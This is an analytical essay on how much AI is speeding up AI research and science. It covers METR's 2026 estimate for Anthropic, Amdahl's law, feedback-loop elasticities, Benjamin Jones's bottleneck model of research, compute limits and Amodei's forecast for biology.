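The best available estimate of the overall effect comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. Anthropic gave METR data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and let it interview staff. In its report of 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic is improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

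The main measurement of the speed-up in AI research uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not cause this. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though this share is very uncertain. If 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 comes from AI, then AI alone sped up progress about 1.7 times.

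Anthropic's own estimates are slightly lower than METR's. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, compares METR's figure with the ones Anthropic published alongside its models, which are at least 1.5 for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic has not released. Thezvi concedes that, with public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The evidence for a continuing acceleration therefore depends partly on models that outsiders cannot test.

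METR notes that the estimate may be too high because the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real improvement, and because progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make current progress look faster. The estimate could also be too low if automating more research tasks speeds up progress again. Readers cannot check most of this because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR found most useful, arguing that the details could help other developers accelerate.

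Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that METR takes no payment from AI companies but relies on them for access and free use of their models. However, thezvi writes that the METR team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so the result did not confirm what they already believed. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but wrote that it is "hard to say exactly how much" AI speeds up the research.

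### From more code to faster progress

Anthropic's engineers merge eight times as much code, and its staff believe that they are 12 times as productive, yet its models improve only about twice as fast. Amdahl's law gives a rough estimate of how much of the work AI speeds up. If AI makes staff 12 times faster at a share f of the work that sets the pace, and the overall speed-up is 1.9, then f is about 52%. If staff overestimate themselves and the true figure is 4, f is about 63%. With the speed-up of 1.7 that METR's 80% implies, these shares fall to 45% and 55%. In all four cases, roughly half of the work that sets the pace at Anthropic seems to go about as fast as before. The calculation treats the amount of work as fixed, although Anthropic's staff clearly attempt more than they used to.

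Anthropic reports that human code review became a bottleneck once its staff began to produce more code. The company now has an automated reviewer that would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website, according to its own retrospective analysis. Anthropic's staff also come up with far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue. At OpenAI, high-level planning still makes up a very small fraction of what agents produce.

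Some of the extra code is probably worth less than the code engineers wrote before. Kwa, a METR researcher giving only his own opinion, argues that if coding took half of an engineer's time and each piece of research needed a fixed amount of code, even instant coding would only double the output of code, because the other work would still take as long. An eightfold increase therefore means that engineers now write more code for each piece of research, for example to test ideas they would once have dismissed untested.

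The same limit applies to training models. Cunningham and colleagues consider a method with two necessary processes, only one of which AI can improve. If both use the same amount of computing power, training can at most become twice as efficient. They expect AI to help most where checking takes few resources, such as making a finished model run faster, and least where it takes many, such as designing a new type of model. Some gains also have a ceiling. For example, software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. They therefore expect progress to come in spurts, slowing when AI exhausts the easy part of a problem and picking up when it can also help with the rest.

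AI can also shorten the wait for help, which measures of code output miss. OpenAI's researchers used to ask other teams for help when an experiment failed, and now often ask an agent. Posts in one of the main support channels have declined, and one team has stopped holding its help sessions. Getting an answer without waiting until the afternoon shortens a researcher's cycle time, even if the experiment itself takes as long as before. Biology laboratories have queues for expert help too, so this gain could carry over more easily than the gain from faster coding.

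### The strength of the feedback loop

Cunningham and colleagues use elasticities to judge whether the feedback loop can sustain an acceleration without extra staff or computing power. An elasticity is the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by 1%.

Their central quantity is algorithmic efficiency. If a new method trains an equally capable model with half the computing power, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. It affects the discovery of further improvements in two ways. Existing methods directly make new ones easier or harder to find. They also make models more capable, and more capable models find more improvements. The strength of this second path is the product of its two elasticities, from efficiency to capability and from capability to discovery. The acceleration sustains itself if

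direct effect + (efficiency to capability × capability to discovery) > 1.

The threshold is 1 because the growth rate is the yearly improvement divided by the current level. If algorithms are 1% better, the yearly improvement must be more than 1% larger for the growth rate to rise. With invented elasticities of 0.3 for the direct effect, 2 for efficiency to capability and 0.25 for capability to discovery, the sum is 0.3 + 2 × 0.25 = 0.8. Each improvement then helps the company find the next one, but growth still slows unless the company adds researchers or chips.

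To apply the condition to real data, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange it into a product of three terms.

- The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. Both have roughly tripled every year, so the ratio is 1.
- The response of capability to efficiency is about 6.5. Here capability is the exponential of the Epoch index, so each point on the index multiplies it by about 2.7.
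- The response of research effort to capability is the unknown. For the product to exceed 1, it must be larger than 1/6.5, or about 0.15.

This is the source of the 15% threshold. One more point on the index, the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, has to increase research effort by about 15%. The 9% estimate comes from the survey in which Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released with its first coding agent in February 2025, when studies could not yet show a clear gain from AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded.

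Even 9% is a high estimate. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and they note that labour is only part of research effort. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of training models. If labour had the same share in research effort as a whole, a fourfold gain per researcher would raise total effort by a factor of only about 1.6, or 3% per point.

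However, the average over 16 points may hide a recent rise. The gain reported by Anthropic's staff doubled between Mythos 5 and the best internal model of October. Taken at face value, the doubling would meet the condition if the newer model is less than 4.5 points ahead, or less than 1.5 points if labour counts for a third. The staff's answers are too unreliable to settle whether the condition is met, but they show how quickly the estimate could change. In a note for METR, two of the paper's authors call the effect of more capable models on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain link in the loop, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

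AI progress can double in pace without becoming self-sustaining. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models this with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections. The number is the potential gain from an improvement, multiplied by the share of that gain that survives testing, review and integration into the next model, and divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. Small improvements grow from one generation of models to the next if the number is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. In Burtsev's model, more staff or chips speed up progress without changing the number, so a company can move fast even when it is below 1. Progress can also look ordinary at first when the number is above 1.

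Burtsev also finds that the length of the development cycle limits the acceleration, because an improvement helps the next round of research only once it is part of a finished model. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, a small gain grows by at most 50% every six months, however many experiments run in parallel. If a science needed five years to turn an improvement into better tools, the same reproduction number would give that growth only every five years.

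### What computing power does to the limit

Machine learning reached its present pace with inputs that few other sciences could expect. In the estimates Cunningham and colleagues use, the staff of leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips grew 3.3-fold. If AI increases the amount of thinking faster than the number of chips grows, experiments may have to wait for computing power. Economists' estimates of whether human or AI researchers can make up for scarce computing power are inconclusive.

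On 7 August 2026, OpenAI limited work on its Astra model for security reasons. In the following week, the computing power used for training experiments on models of that class fell by 59.2%, while the amount used for other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the loss. This is some indirect evidence that chips were scarce, because researchers apparently had other experiments ready to run. However, they may have filled idle chips with less valuable work.

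Agents also use chips. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months. As long as the total supply of chips is fixed, a chip that is running an agent cannot be used for an experiment.

Better algorithms may also be useless without more computing power. Past improvements in training methods have helped large models more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithm quality and training compute. With 10 units of compute, improving the algorithms from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but improving them from 10 to 20 adds nothing unless compute also increases. The real relationship is surely less strict, and past improvements may have favored large models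 only because companies with ever more chips had no reason to look for methods that suit small ones.

METR saw no sign that Anthropic would face a serious bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months. It says it is not confident in this conclusion and that its understanding of these limits changed several times during the investigation. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the conclusion.

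### Narrow and broad gains

METR's estimate of about 2 applies to well-defined tasks, so it mostly measures what Cunningham and colleagues call narrow capabilities, the kind that help to improve algorithms. Broad capabilities will accelerate too only if they keep improving as algorithms get better. Suppose one doubling of algorithmic efficiency makes a model better both at optimising code and at planning an experiment with cells. If the next doubling improves only the code, AI research can go on accelerating while the model becomes no more useful to a biologist. Cunningham and colleagues find this plausible because computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation problems, whereas practical fields may lack the data for a model to learn from.

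They expect such an acceleration to produce breakthroughs in mathematics, and perhaps in computational chemistry, but slow progress in messier fields. Those fields could benefit if a system optimizing only for its test scores finds a way to learn from very few examples, which would help most where data are expensive.

Anthropic is more optimistic about transfer. It expects that systems able to automate AI research would have skills that carry over to the rest of science, and that they might help run more productive clinical trials. But it acknowledges that more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use.

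## Economic models of research with bottlenecks

Amdahl's law accounts for time but not money. When AI does a laboratory's data analysis for almost nothing, the laboratory can spend the savings on more experiments, and its field may advance faster than the law predicts. A 2025 model of research by the economist Benjamin Jones includes this effect and gives speed-ups from 1.44 to 225, depending on the inputs. Biology's place in that range depends on how much of its work AI can take over and whether money can make up for slow experiments.

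### From tasks to progress

Jones treats research as a large number of tasks, such as reading papers, running an assay or writing code. People can do all of them, and machines can do some. His machines include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI. A field's progress depends on the outputs of all its tasks, combined in a generalised mean:

rate of progress ∝ (average of r^θ)^(1/θ), with θ below zero.

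Here ∝ means "is proportional to", r is the output of one task, and θ is the complementarity parameter, which sets how strongly the tasks depend on one another. If two tasks have outputs of 1 and 100, their ordinary average (θ = 1) is 50.5, their geometric mean (θ = 0) is 10 and their harmonic mean (θ = −1) is 1.98. The harmonic mean never rises above 2, however much the stronger task improves. Jones uses θ = −1 in most of his examples.

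The laboratory has a fixed budget, and each task has a cost per unit of output, c. For a person, c is the wage divided by productivity, and for a machine it is the machine's price divided by productivity. The laboratory uses a machine for a task only if the machine's c is no higher than a person's. The automated share is the fraction of tasks that meet this condition.

To make the most progress, the laboratory has to divide the budget so that an extra dollar does equal good at every task. With θ = −1, an extra unit of output at a task adds progress in proportion to 1/r², and a dollar buys 1/c units. So 1/(c × r²) has to be the same for all tasks, which means that a task four times as expensive per unit gets half the output and twice the money. With the budget divided this way, progress per dollar is proportional to

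1 / (average of √c)².

A task that becomes free drops out of this average. If the remaining tasks took up a share u of the original spending, the field's speed-up is 1/u². For other values of θ, the exponent on u is 1 − 1/θ instead of 2. The value of u depends on the automated share and the productivity of the machines, while θ determines how much the speed-up grows as u shrinks.

Pay accounts for about two thirds of research spending in official US and OECD figures, so Jones assigns the other third to machines. He then assumes that some of the tasks become infinitely productive, which gives an upper limit for each case.

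| Tasks at which machines become infinitely productive | Share of original spending on the other tasks | Speed-up (θ = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks that machines already do | 2/3 | 2.25 |
| Half of the tasks that machines already do | 5/6 | 1.44 |
| All existing machine tasks and 25% of human tasks | 1/2 | 4 |
| All existing machine tasks and 90% of human tasks | 1/15 | 225 |

The second case is included because much of the non-labour spending pays for buildings, materials and instruments that AI cannot replace. The last two cases don't account for this. If half of the machine spending goes on equipment that AI doesn't improve, the same formula gives 18 instead of 225, and 2.25 instead of 4.

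The speed-up also falls well short of the limits when machine productivity is very large but finite. Suppose machines do half of all tasks today, as Jones assumes, and AI takes over 90% of the human ones. Progress would be about 14 times as fast if machines became 10 times as productive, and about 133 times as fast if they became 1,000 times as productive. If machines took over every human task but stayed at their present average productivity, progress would be only 2.25 times as fast.

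The model also gives the returns to intelligence, meaning how much progress speeds up when reasoning improves and everything else stays fixed. If machines become 1% more productive, progress speeds up by 1% times their share of spending, or about a third of a percent. The gain shrinks as machines improve, because their share of spending falls.

All these speed-ups describe the initial jump in growth. Jones cites evidence that gains in economic productivity and computer chips get harder to achieve as each field advances. Suppose a field improves by the same absolute amount each year, so that its percentage growth halves whenever its level doubles. A 2.25-fold speed-up would raise growth from 2% to 4.5%, but growth would fall back to 2.25% once the level had doubled.

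A lasting speed-up therefore needs AI to keep taking over tasks. Clancy's *What if we could automate invention?* illustrates this with a simplified version of a growth model by Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. The number of inventors grows by 0.7% a year, and each step in technology takes twice as much work as the last, so a step takes a century. If machines take over 2.3% of the remaining human tasks every year, the people they free move to the tasks that are left, so the labour on each of those tasks grows by 3% a year and a step takes 23 years. This pace is the same whether machines do 1% or 99% of the tasks, and it accelerates without limit only if they do all of them.

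### Why 225 and not 15

If 1/15 of the work is not sped up, Amdahl's law limits the overall speed-up to 15. Jones's figure is the square of this, 225, because the laboratory can also reallocate its money.

Before AI, the laboratory divides its budget among tasks in proportion to how much each one holds back progress. If AI makes 14/15 of the work free and unlimited while spending on the rest stays the same, progress is 15 times as fast. This is Amdahl's law with shares of money in place of shares of time. The laboratory then spends the freed 14/15 of its budget on the remaining tasks, which get 15 times as much money and produce 15 times as much. The two gains multiply to 225. In the same way, the 4 in the table is 2 times 2, and the 2.25 is 1.5 times 1.5.

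A larger budget can buy more mice but can't make them age faster. Suppose a hypothetical mouse study takes 24 months, 16 of them spent waiting for the animals to age, and keeping the animals costs 1/15 of the budget. If AI makes everything else instant and free, the budget model gives a speed-up of 225. But each study still takes 16 months, so a single study is only 1.5 times as fast, although the laboratory can now run 15 times as many at once.

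Extra studies help more when the laboratory can plan them in advance. Suppose a research programme needs ten studies, each of which depends on the result of the one before. It used to take 20 years, and with AI it takes a little over 13, or 16 months per study. If every study answers a yes-or-no question, the laboratory can prepare for both answers and cover four rounds by running 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 studies at the same time. The programme then takes three waits of 16 months, or four years, a speed-up of five over the original 20. If each study has ten possible outcomes, running 15 studies at a time, with 15 times as many animals, covers only two rounds, and the programme takes almost seven years.

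A budget model can estimate how much progress a field gets for its money each year if its studies can run side by side, but it cannot predict when a particular result will arrive. A calendar model such as Amdahl's law can do that if it includes the waiting time, but it leaves out what a laboratory gains by running more studies. *The Novelty Bottleneck* makes a similar distinction. Its model covers only the mental effort of people who direct AI agents, and it treats laboratory work and clinical trials as a separate, additional bottleneck.

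The choice of model matters for forecasts of a tenfold speed-up. Jones uses that figure as the threshold for "transformative" AI, and Amodei's forecast for biology is roughly as large. With infinitely productive machines and θ = −1, the budget model gives a tenfold speed-up once AI has taken over about 53% of human tasks. Jones concludes that even millions of artificial geniuses would fall short of this threshold if more than half of human research tasks require work outside a computer. In a calendar model with the same shares, AI would have to take over more than 85% of human tasks. If half of the machine share is also spent on equipment that AI cannot speed up, the budget model gives a tenfold speed-up once AI has taken over 78% of human tasks, but the calendar model never gives more than a sixfold speed-up.

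The two models also give different estimates of how much AI research has been automated. Anthropic's models have recently improved about 1.9 times as fast as before. If AI caused all of this speed-up by making part of the research free, it automated 47% of the work according to Amdahl's law but only 27% according to Jones's model.

Jones assumes that wages and prices stay the same however laboratories spend their money, which he considers reasonable because research makes up only about 3% of the economy. The assumption is weaker for specialised inputs. If every laboratory wanted 15 times as many aged mice, breeders would probably raise their prices long before they had enough animals, and the number of volunteers for clinical trials might hardly grow.

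### Estimates of θ

Jones's main evidence for θ = −1 is his 2019 study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which fitted a formula like the one above separately to hundreds of scientific and technological fields. θ was below zero in all of them, and about −1 in the median field. But the study measured how far a strong researcher can make up for a weak one. θ could be different when a million fast analysts have to make up for a shortage of incubators.

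Jones also offers informal tests for θ. If a mistake in one step can ruin the whole result, θ is zero or lower. If a huge improvement in one step has not transformed the field, θ is likely to be low. Jones says that inverting one large regression matrix by hand would take him a lifetime, whereas his computer does it in a minute, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate.

This is decent evidence of bottlenecks, but we can't infer the value of θ from it. Economics might have gained little from computers because its tasks depend strictly on one another, because regressions were a small part of the work, or because economists used the computers to take on harder questions. These are separate quantities in the formula, so a forecaster who attributes the whole shortfall to θ would be too pessimistic about a tool that takes over many tasks at once.

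### Computing power and researchers in AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimate how well researchers and computing power can replace each other in AI research, using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their measure is the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − θ), so a θ of −1 corresponds to a σ of 0.5. More of one input can make up for a shortage of the other if σ is above 1, but the scarce input becomes a bottleneck if σ is below 1.

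The estimate relies on how companies responded as computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and σ measures the strength of that response. If computing power becomes ten times cheaper relative to pay, a company uses about three times as much of it per researcher if σ = 0.5, and about 380 times as much if σ = 2.58.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58 when they counted computing power directly. This corresponds to a θ of about 0.6, which would mean there is no bottleneck, since enough reasoning could make up for any shortage of chips. When they instead counted experiments close to the size of the largest models, they estimated σ at −0.10. Such experiments became more expensive, because models grew faster than computing power got cheaper. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean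 that extra reasoning is useless without extra experiments.

Neither figure is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no data on how much computing power each company used for research, so they assumed that it was always a third of what the company used for training. The number of large experiments a company could run therefore never changes in their data, and they acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The one-third comes from a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for the same company and year in which experiments took nine times as much computing power as final training runs.

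Whitfill and Wu report that their results hold up qualitatively in all their checks. However, when they calculated computing prices differently, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below 1 and so implies a bottleneck. The second estimate is uncertain too. The larger of its two standard errors is 0.42, so even the 0.5 that corresponds to Jones's θ = −1 is within the margin of error.

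The two results conflict on whether researchers can learn enough from small experiments, which matters for other sciences too. If a test on a small model predicts how a large one will behave, a clever researcher can make do with few chips. The corresponding question in medicine is predictive validity, or how well results in cells and mice predict what happens in patients. A good cell test would let researchers replace some slow experiments with fast ones, which would raise θ.

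### How much AI research depends on equipment

Of two fields with the same θ, the one that spends more on machines gains more when they improve. In *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson estimated this for deep learning, the method behind current AI. They collected 151 image-recognition models from 2012 to 2021 and measured how much each improved on its predecessors, how much computing power it used and how strong its research team was. To rate the teams, they trained a neural network to predict a paper's citations from its authors' earlier records.

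In the pooled data, 1% more computing power was associated with about 0.15–0.18% faster progress, and 1% more research talent with about 0.3%. From such estimates, Besiroglu and colleagues conclude that a company doing this kind of research should spend 29–44% of its budget on computing. In science and engineering at US universities, equipment and software account for 3–20% of spending, depending on the field.

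With these shares and θ = −1, Jones's formula implies that making machines infinitely productive at the tasks they already do would make deep learning research 2 to 3.2 times as fast, and research in the university fields 1.06 to 1.6 times as fast. The comparison is rough because the university figures are actual spending, whereas the deep learning figures are the model's recommended spending. The deep learning data also cover only image recognition and end before AI agents could do any of the work. Still, a forecaster who applied the deep learning figure to a university laboratory would probably overestimate the gain from better machines.

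Besiroglu and colleagues argue that if other sciences adopt deep learning, research in those sciences will come to depend more on equipment, which investors can expand much faster than the number of scientists grows. They estimate that this would make US productivity grow 1.7 to 2 times as fast as its average over the past 70 years. They assume that the extra computing power is useful even in fields that may be short of measurements instead.

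### Does θ differ between fields?

The table repeats Jones's four cases for other values of θ. The last column shows the extreme in which no task can make up for any other.

| Tasks at which machines become infinitely productive | θ = −0.5 | θ = −1 | θ = −2 | θ = −∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of existing machine tasks | 1.7 | 1.44 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| All existing machine tasks | 3.4 | 2.25 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
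| Also 25% of human tasks | 8 | 4 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Also 90% of human tasks | 3,375 | 225 | 58 | 15 |

If AI takes over few tasks, θ makes a modest difference to the forecast, and the automated share matters more. Once AI does most of the tasks, an error in θ changes the result more than tenfold.

θ may well be lower in slow sciences. An AI company can move a chip from one experiment to another within hours, and it can test an idea on a small model first. A biologist cannot use a spare microscope in place of a mouse colony, and a shorter study may miss the effect of age. θ probably also depends on how much time researchers have to adapt. Over a few months a laboratory has to work with the equipment and staff it has, but over ten years it can reorganise around the inputs that have become cheaper.

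This remains guesswork, since Ahmadpoor and Jones compared people and Whitfill and Wu studied only AI companies. Jones attributes most of the difference between fields to the tasks involved. A superintelligent system could speed up pure mathematics or software design enormously, because reasoning makes up nearly all the work, but the acceleration might be modest in drug development or particle physics, where experiments are a large part of it. A cautious forecaster could use −1 for biology and also show the results for −2, rather than borrow a value from AI companies.

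### From fields to the whole economy

Bottlenecks also exist between fields. Making computer chips twice as good doesn't make people's lives twice as good, because people still need housing, food and medical care. In *AI and Our Economic Future*, the economist Charles Jones expects such "weak links" to slow any acceleration of growth. He notes that desktop computers have 100 million times more transistors than the computers people had in the 1970s, but their users are not 100 million times more productive.

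Benjamin Jones describes a double bottleneck, in which the slowest tasks hold back each field and the slowest fields hold back the economy. Suppose five equally important fields combine in the same way as tasks, with θ = −1. One field becomes 225 times as fast and the other four become 1.44 times as fast. The ordinary average of the five speed-ups is 46, but the combined speed-up is only 1.8. Health works in a similar way. Someone cured of heart disease can still die of cancer or develop dementia, so a large gain in lifespan requires progress against many diseases.

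Even small speed-ups can have large effects over time. In Jones's account, US productivity has grown by about 1.8% a year since the Industrial Revolution. A 1.44-fold speed-up would raise this to 2.6%. After 150 years, living standards would be nearly 50 times as high as today, compared with about 15 times at 1.8%.

### When AI changes the method

The most serious objection to these models is that AI might change how a field does research, and therefore which tasks it involves. Every figure in the tables is based on the assumption that the field keeps doing the same tasks, some with better machines. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) distinguish ordinary innovations, whose effect on productivity growth fades once everyone has adopted them, from "inventions in the method of invention". The latter make research more efficient by improving observation, analysis, communication or organisation,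 and their effects last much longer.

Clancy gives the example most relevant to biology, in which machines can analyse data but only people can run experiments. If a field can make the same discoveries with far fewer experiments and far more analysis, growth accelerates as if machines could do everything. But Clancy thinks the human part will probably remain an important bottleneck for a large subset of research tasks.

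In Jones's formula, the speed-up reaches its limit of 2.25 when machines become infinitely productive at everything they already do. But if a new method halves the number of experiments that each advance requires, the speed-up doubles to 4.5. In a calendar model with the same shares, it rises from 1.5 to 3. In both models, the whole project gets the full gain from needing fewer experiments.

New tools can also add tasks. In a comment on Jones's paper, Bronwyn Hall points out that computers transformed important calculations in particle physics, but people still perform a large share of the important research tasks. AI would add a lot of checking. *The Novelty Bottleneck* shows that an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time. Someone then has to check the work at regular intervals, and longer jobs need more checking. In a laboratory,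 a single missed error could waste a 16-month study.

So the models can't be used to predict whether AI will shorten or lengthen the list of tasks. Optimism about biology depends on the list getting shorter, which is a biological claim that economic theory cannot settle. For a new cell test to replace a mouse study, someone has to show that it predicts patient outcomes as well as the mouse study did.

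### Measuring a field task by task

Jones proposes measuring the inputs for each field instead of assuming them. Researchers would first define the outcome they care about and list the tasks that lead to it. For each task, they would compare how many correct results a dollar buys from AI and from people. The automated share consists of the tasks that AI does at least as cheaply as people.

AI developers already publish some of the necessary data. PaperBench, released in 2025, tests how well AI systems can replicate 20 machine learning papers, using 8,316 separately graded tasks. The best system at the time scored 21%. However, replicating a paper is easier to grade than new research, and a version for biology would need physical tasks as well as computer work.

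Researchers would also have to average the results differently. Tests usually report the percentage of correct answers, which is an ordinary average and suits an exam. For work in which a single mistake can ruin the whole result, such as engineering a building, Jones prefers an average that gives more weight to the weakest tasks. Suppose AI is 100 times as productive as people at nine tasks and equally productive at the tenth. The ordinary average of these productivity ratios is 90, but Jones's index with θ = −1 gives 28.

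Researchers could estimate θ by varying the inputs and measuring the outcome. For example, they could randomly give some laboratories twice as much analysis, others twice as much laboratory work and a third group both. If the two kinds of work matter equally and θ is −1, doubling either one raises progress by 33% and doubling both raises it by 100%. If one could fully replace the other, doubling either one alone would raise progress by 50%. The experiment would be expensive in a slow science, but it would provide an estimate of θ for machines in a wet laboratory.

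Jones's measurements would record what each task costs but not how long it takes. For a slow science, researchers would have to record both. Breeding mice to the right genotype, for example, would then show up as a small expense and a wait of many months.

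## Arguments and growth models for a large speed-up in every field

Forecasters who expect the largest speed-ups know that some experiments involve waiting, for example for mice to age. They think AI will get around such waits by inventing faster methods, choosing experiments better and running many more of them at once. Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* gives the most detailed version of this argument for biology. Other researchers have built similar reasoning into growth models, which calculate how technology improves as research effort grows.

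### Amodei's forecast for biology

In the essay, Amodei forecasts 50 to 100 years of biological progress in the 5 to 10 years after the arrival of what he calls powerful AI, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He assumes this AI can do nearly everything biologists do, including inventing methods and running experiments through robots or human assistants, and asks how much faster biology would move. He therefore assumes that skills transfer to biology, rather than extrapolating from AI companies, and argues only that faster tasks would speed up the science.

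Amodei names five things that limit what intelligence can achieve: the speed of the physical world, a lack of data, the complexity of some systems, constraints that people impose, and the laws of physics. In biology the first three matter most. Cell cultures take days or weeks, and measurements leave out a lot. His own data from mass spectrometry, which identifies proteins by their mass, did not show which types of cell the proteins came from. He thinks only the laws of physics are absolute and that, given time, intelligence could get around the other limits, for example by finding a way to learn from cells in a dish what now takes live animals.

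Amodei bases his estimate on a small number of discoveries, mostly tools for measuring or altering living systems, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. About one arrives each year, and together they arguably drive more than half of the progress in biology. He thinks they could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers.

Ten times as many discoveries would not necessarily make biology progress ten times as fast. If the discoveries account for half of all progress and the other half continues at its old pace, biology moves 5.5 times as fast. If the two halves depend on each other as strictly as in Jones's model with θ = −1, it moves only 1.8 times as fast. Amodei gets the full factor of ten because he believes everything else in biology and medicine mostly follows from these discoveries.

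Dario Amodei is very sceptical that biology could make 100 years of progress in one year, but he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10. Either would be a speed-up of 100 times or more. He treats them differently because researchers have to run some experiments one after another to learn what they cannot deduce, and ten years leave time for several rounds.

### How well his reasons support the estimate

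Amodei gives four reasons to think more intelligence would produce more of these discoveries. The first is that a tiny number of researchers make them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill instead of luck. But a scientist who has made one major discovery attracts money, equipment and good students, which could produce the same pattern. If skill explains the pattern, AI would need the particular skill of these few people. In Anthropic's test, its models rarely improved on a researcher's choice of next step when that choice was already strong.

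He also argues that many discoveries could have come years earlier. CRISPR is part of the immune system of bacteria, and he writes that scientists had known of it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. But in 1987 researchers had found only a stretch of repeated DNA with no known purpose. Experiments showed in 2007 that it protects bacteria against viruses, and gene editing followed within about six years. So for most of the 25 years, nobody had the facts that the idea depended on, although better scientists might have looked for them sooner.

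Amodei's third reason is that successful projects often had little money and low expectations, so ingenuity must have mattered more than resources. This is some evidence that a shortage of funds isn't what limits discovery, but a cheap project can still take years if it involves growing cells. People also tend to forget the cheap projects that failed, so we don't know how often ingenuity was enough.

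The fourth reason matters most for slow sciences. Amodei believes many of the discoveries, perhaps most, do not depend on one another. If so, their waiting times overlap, and a hundred five-year projects that start together all finish in five years. That is plausible for new laboratory tools but less so for a treatment, which usually needs a biological target, then a molecule that acts on it, then tests in animals and people.

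Together, these reasons make it likely that better thinking would speed up biology, but they don't establish by how much. Amodei acknowledges that his factor of ten is a guess.

### Trials of drugs that work well

Amodei expects clinical trials to be less of an obstacle than they seem. He thinks they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, and proving a small benefit takes a huge study. The statistics support him. If half of all patients recover without a drug, a trial at the usual error rates needs almost 400 patients per group to detect a drug that raises recovery to 60%, but fewer than 20 to detect one that raises it to 90%.

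Better drugs would therefore save much of the time that trials spend recruiting patients. They would not shorten the follow-up, since a trial that measures survival after five years takes five years at any size. They also would not make rare side effects easier to find. Researchers have to treat about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that occurs in one patient in 1,000.

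Amodei's example of a fast trial is the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which regulators approved in nine months and, he argues, should have approved in about two. If a drug takes about a year to develop and researchers need only a few tries, a decade is long enough for a radical change. But the vaccine trials produced results quickly because COVID-19 was spreading fast and many unvaccinated volunteers soon fell ill. Few diseases allow such quick results. Ageing is the hardest case, and Amodei notes that scientists might double the human lifespan within the decade without yet knowing it.

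### Critics who find him too cautious

Some critics think biology could move much faster than Amodei expects. They object that he seems to assume AI will stay only slightly better than the best humans for up to ten years, even though it could become far more capable and numerous. They also doubt that anyone can know in advance that a bottleneck can't be avoided, and suggest that robots alone might speed up experiments tenfold.

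Amodei replies to part of this in a footnote. He expects AI to keep improving but to matter less and less for science as other factors become the main limits on progress. He also writes that the pace he describes is probably close to what society can absorb without extreme turbulence.

Amodei relies on new methods that get around bottlenecks, and the critics are right that he doesn't explain why such methods should run out at a tenfold speed-up. But the critics haven't shown that the methods exist. Even a system far more intelligent than any person might have no substitute for watching patients for five years.

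### A century of technology in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, calculate how much research effort it would take to compress 100 years of technological progress into 10. They use a standard equation from growth economics:

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. The model uses λ = 0.75 because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, so ten times as many researchers make progress 5.6 times as fast. It uses β = 2.4 because ideas get harder to find. Each time technology doubles, the same effort produces less than a fifth of the previous growth rate.

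The number of researchers grows by about 4% a year. At that rate, growth in the equation settles at 0.75 × 4% / 2.4 = 1.25% a year, which MacAskill and Moorhouse treat as the normal pace. Growing ten times as fast takes about 21.5 times as much effort from the start (10^(1/0.75)). To keep up that pace while ideas get harder to find, effort must then grow by 40% a year, which multiplies it by another 29 over ten years. The total increase is about 620-fold, which MacAskill and Moorhouse round up to 1,000. If effort grows at a steady rate instead of jumping at the start, the equation gives an increase of roughly 2,500-fold.

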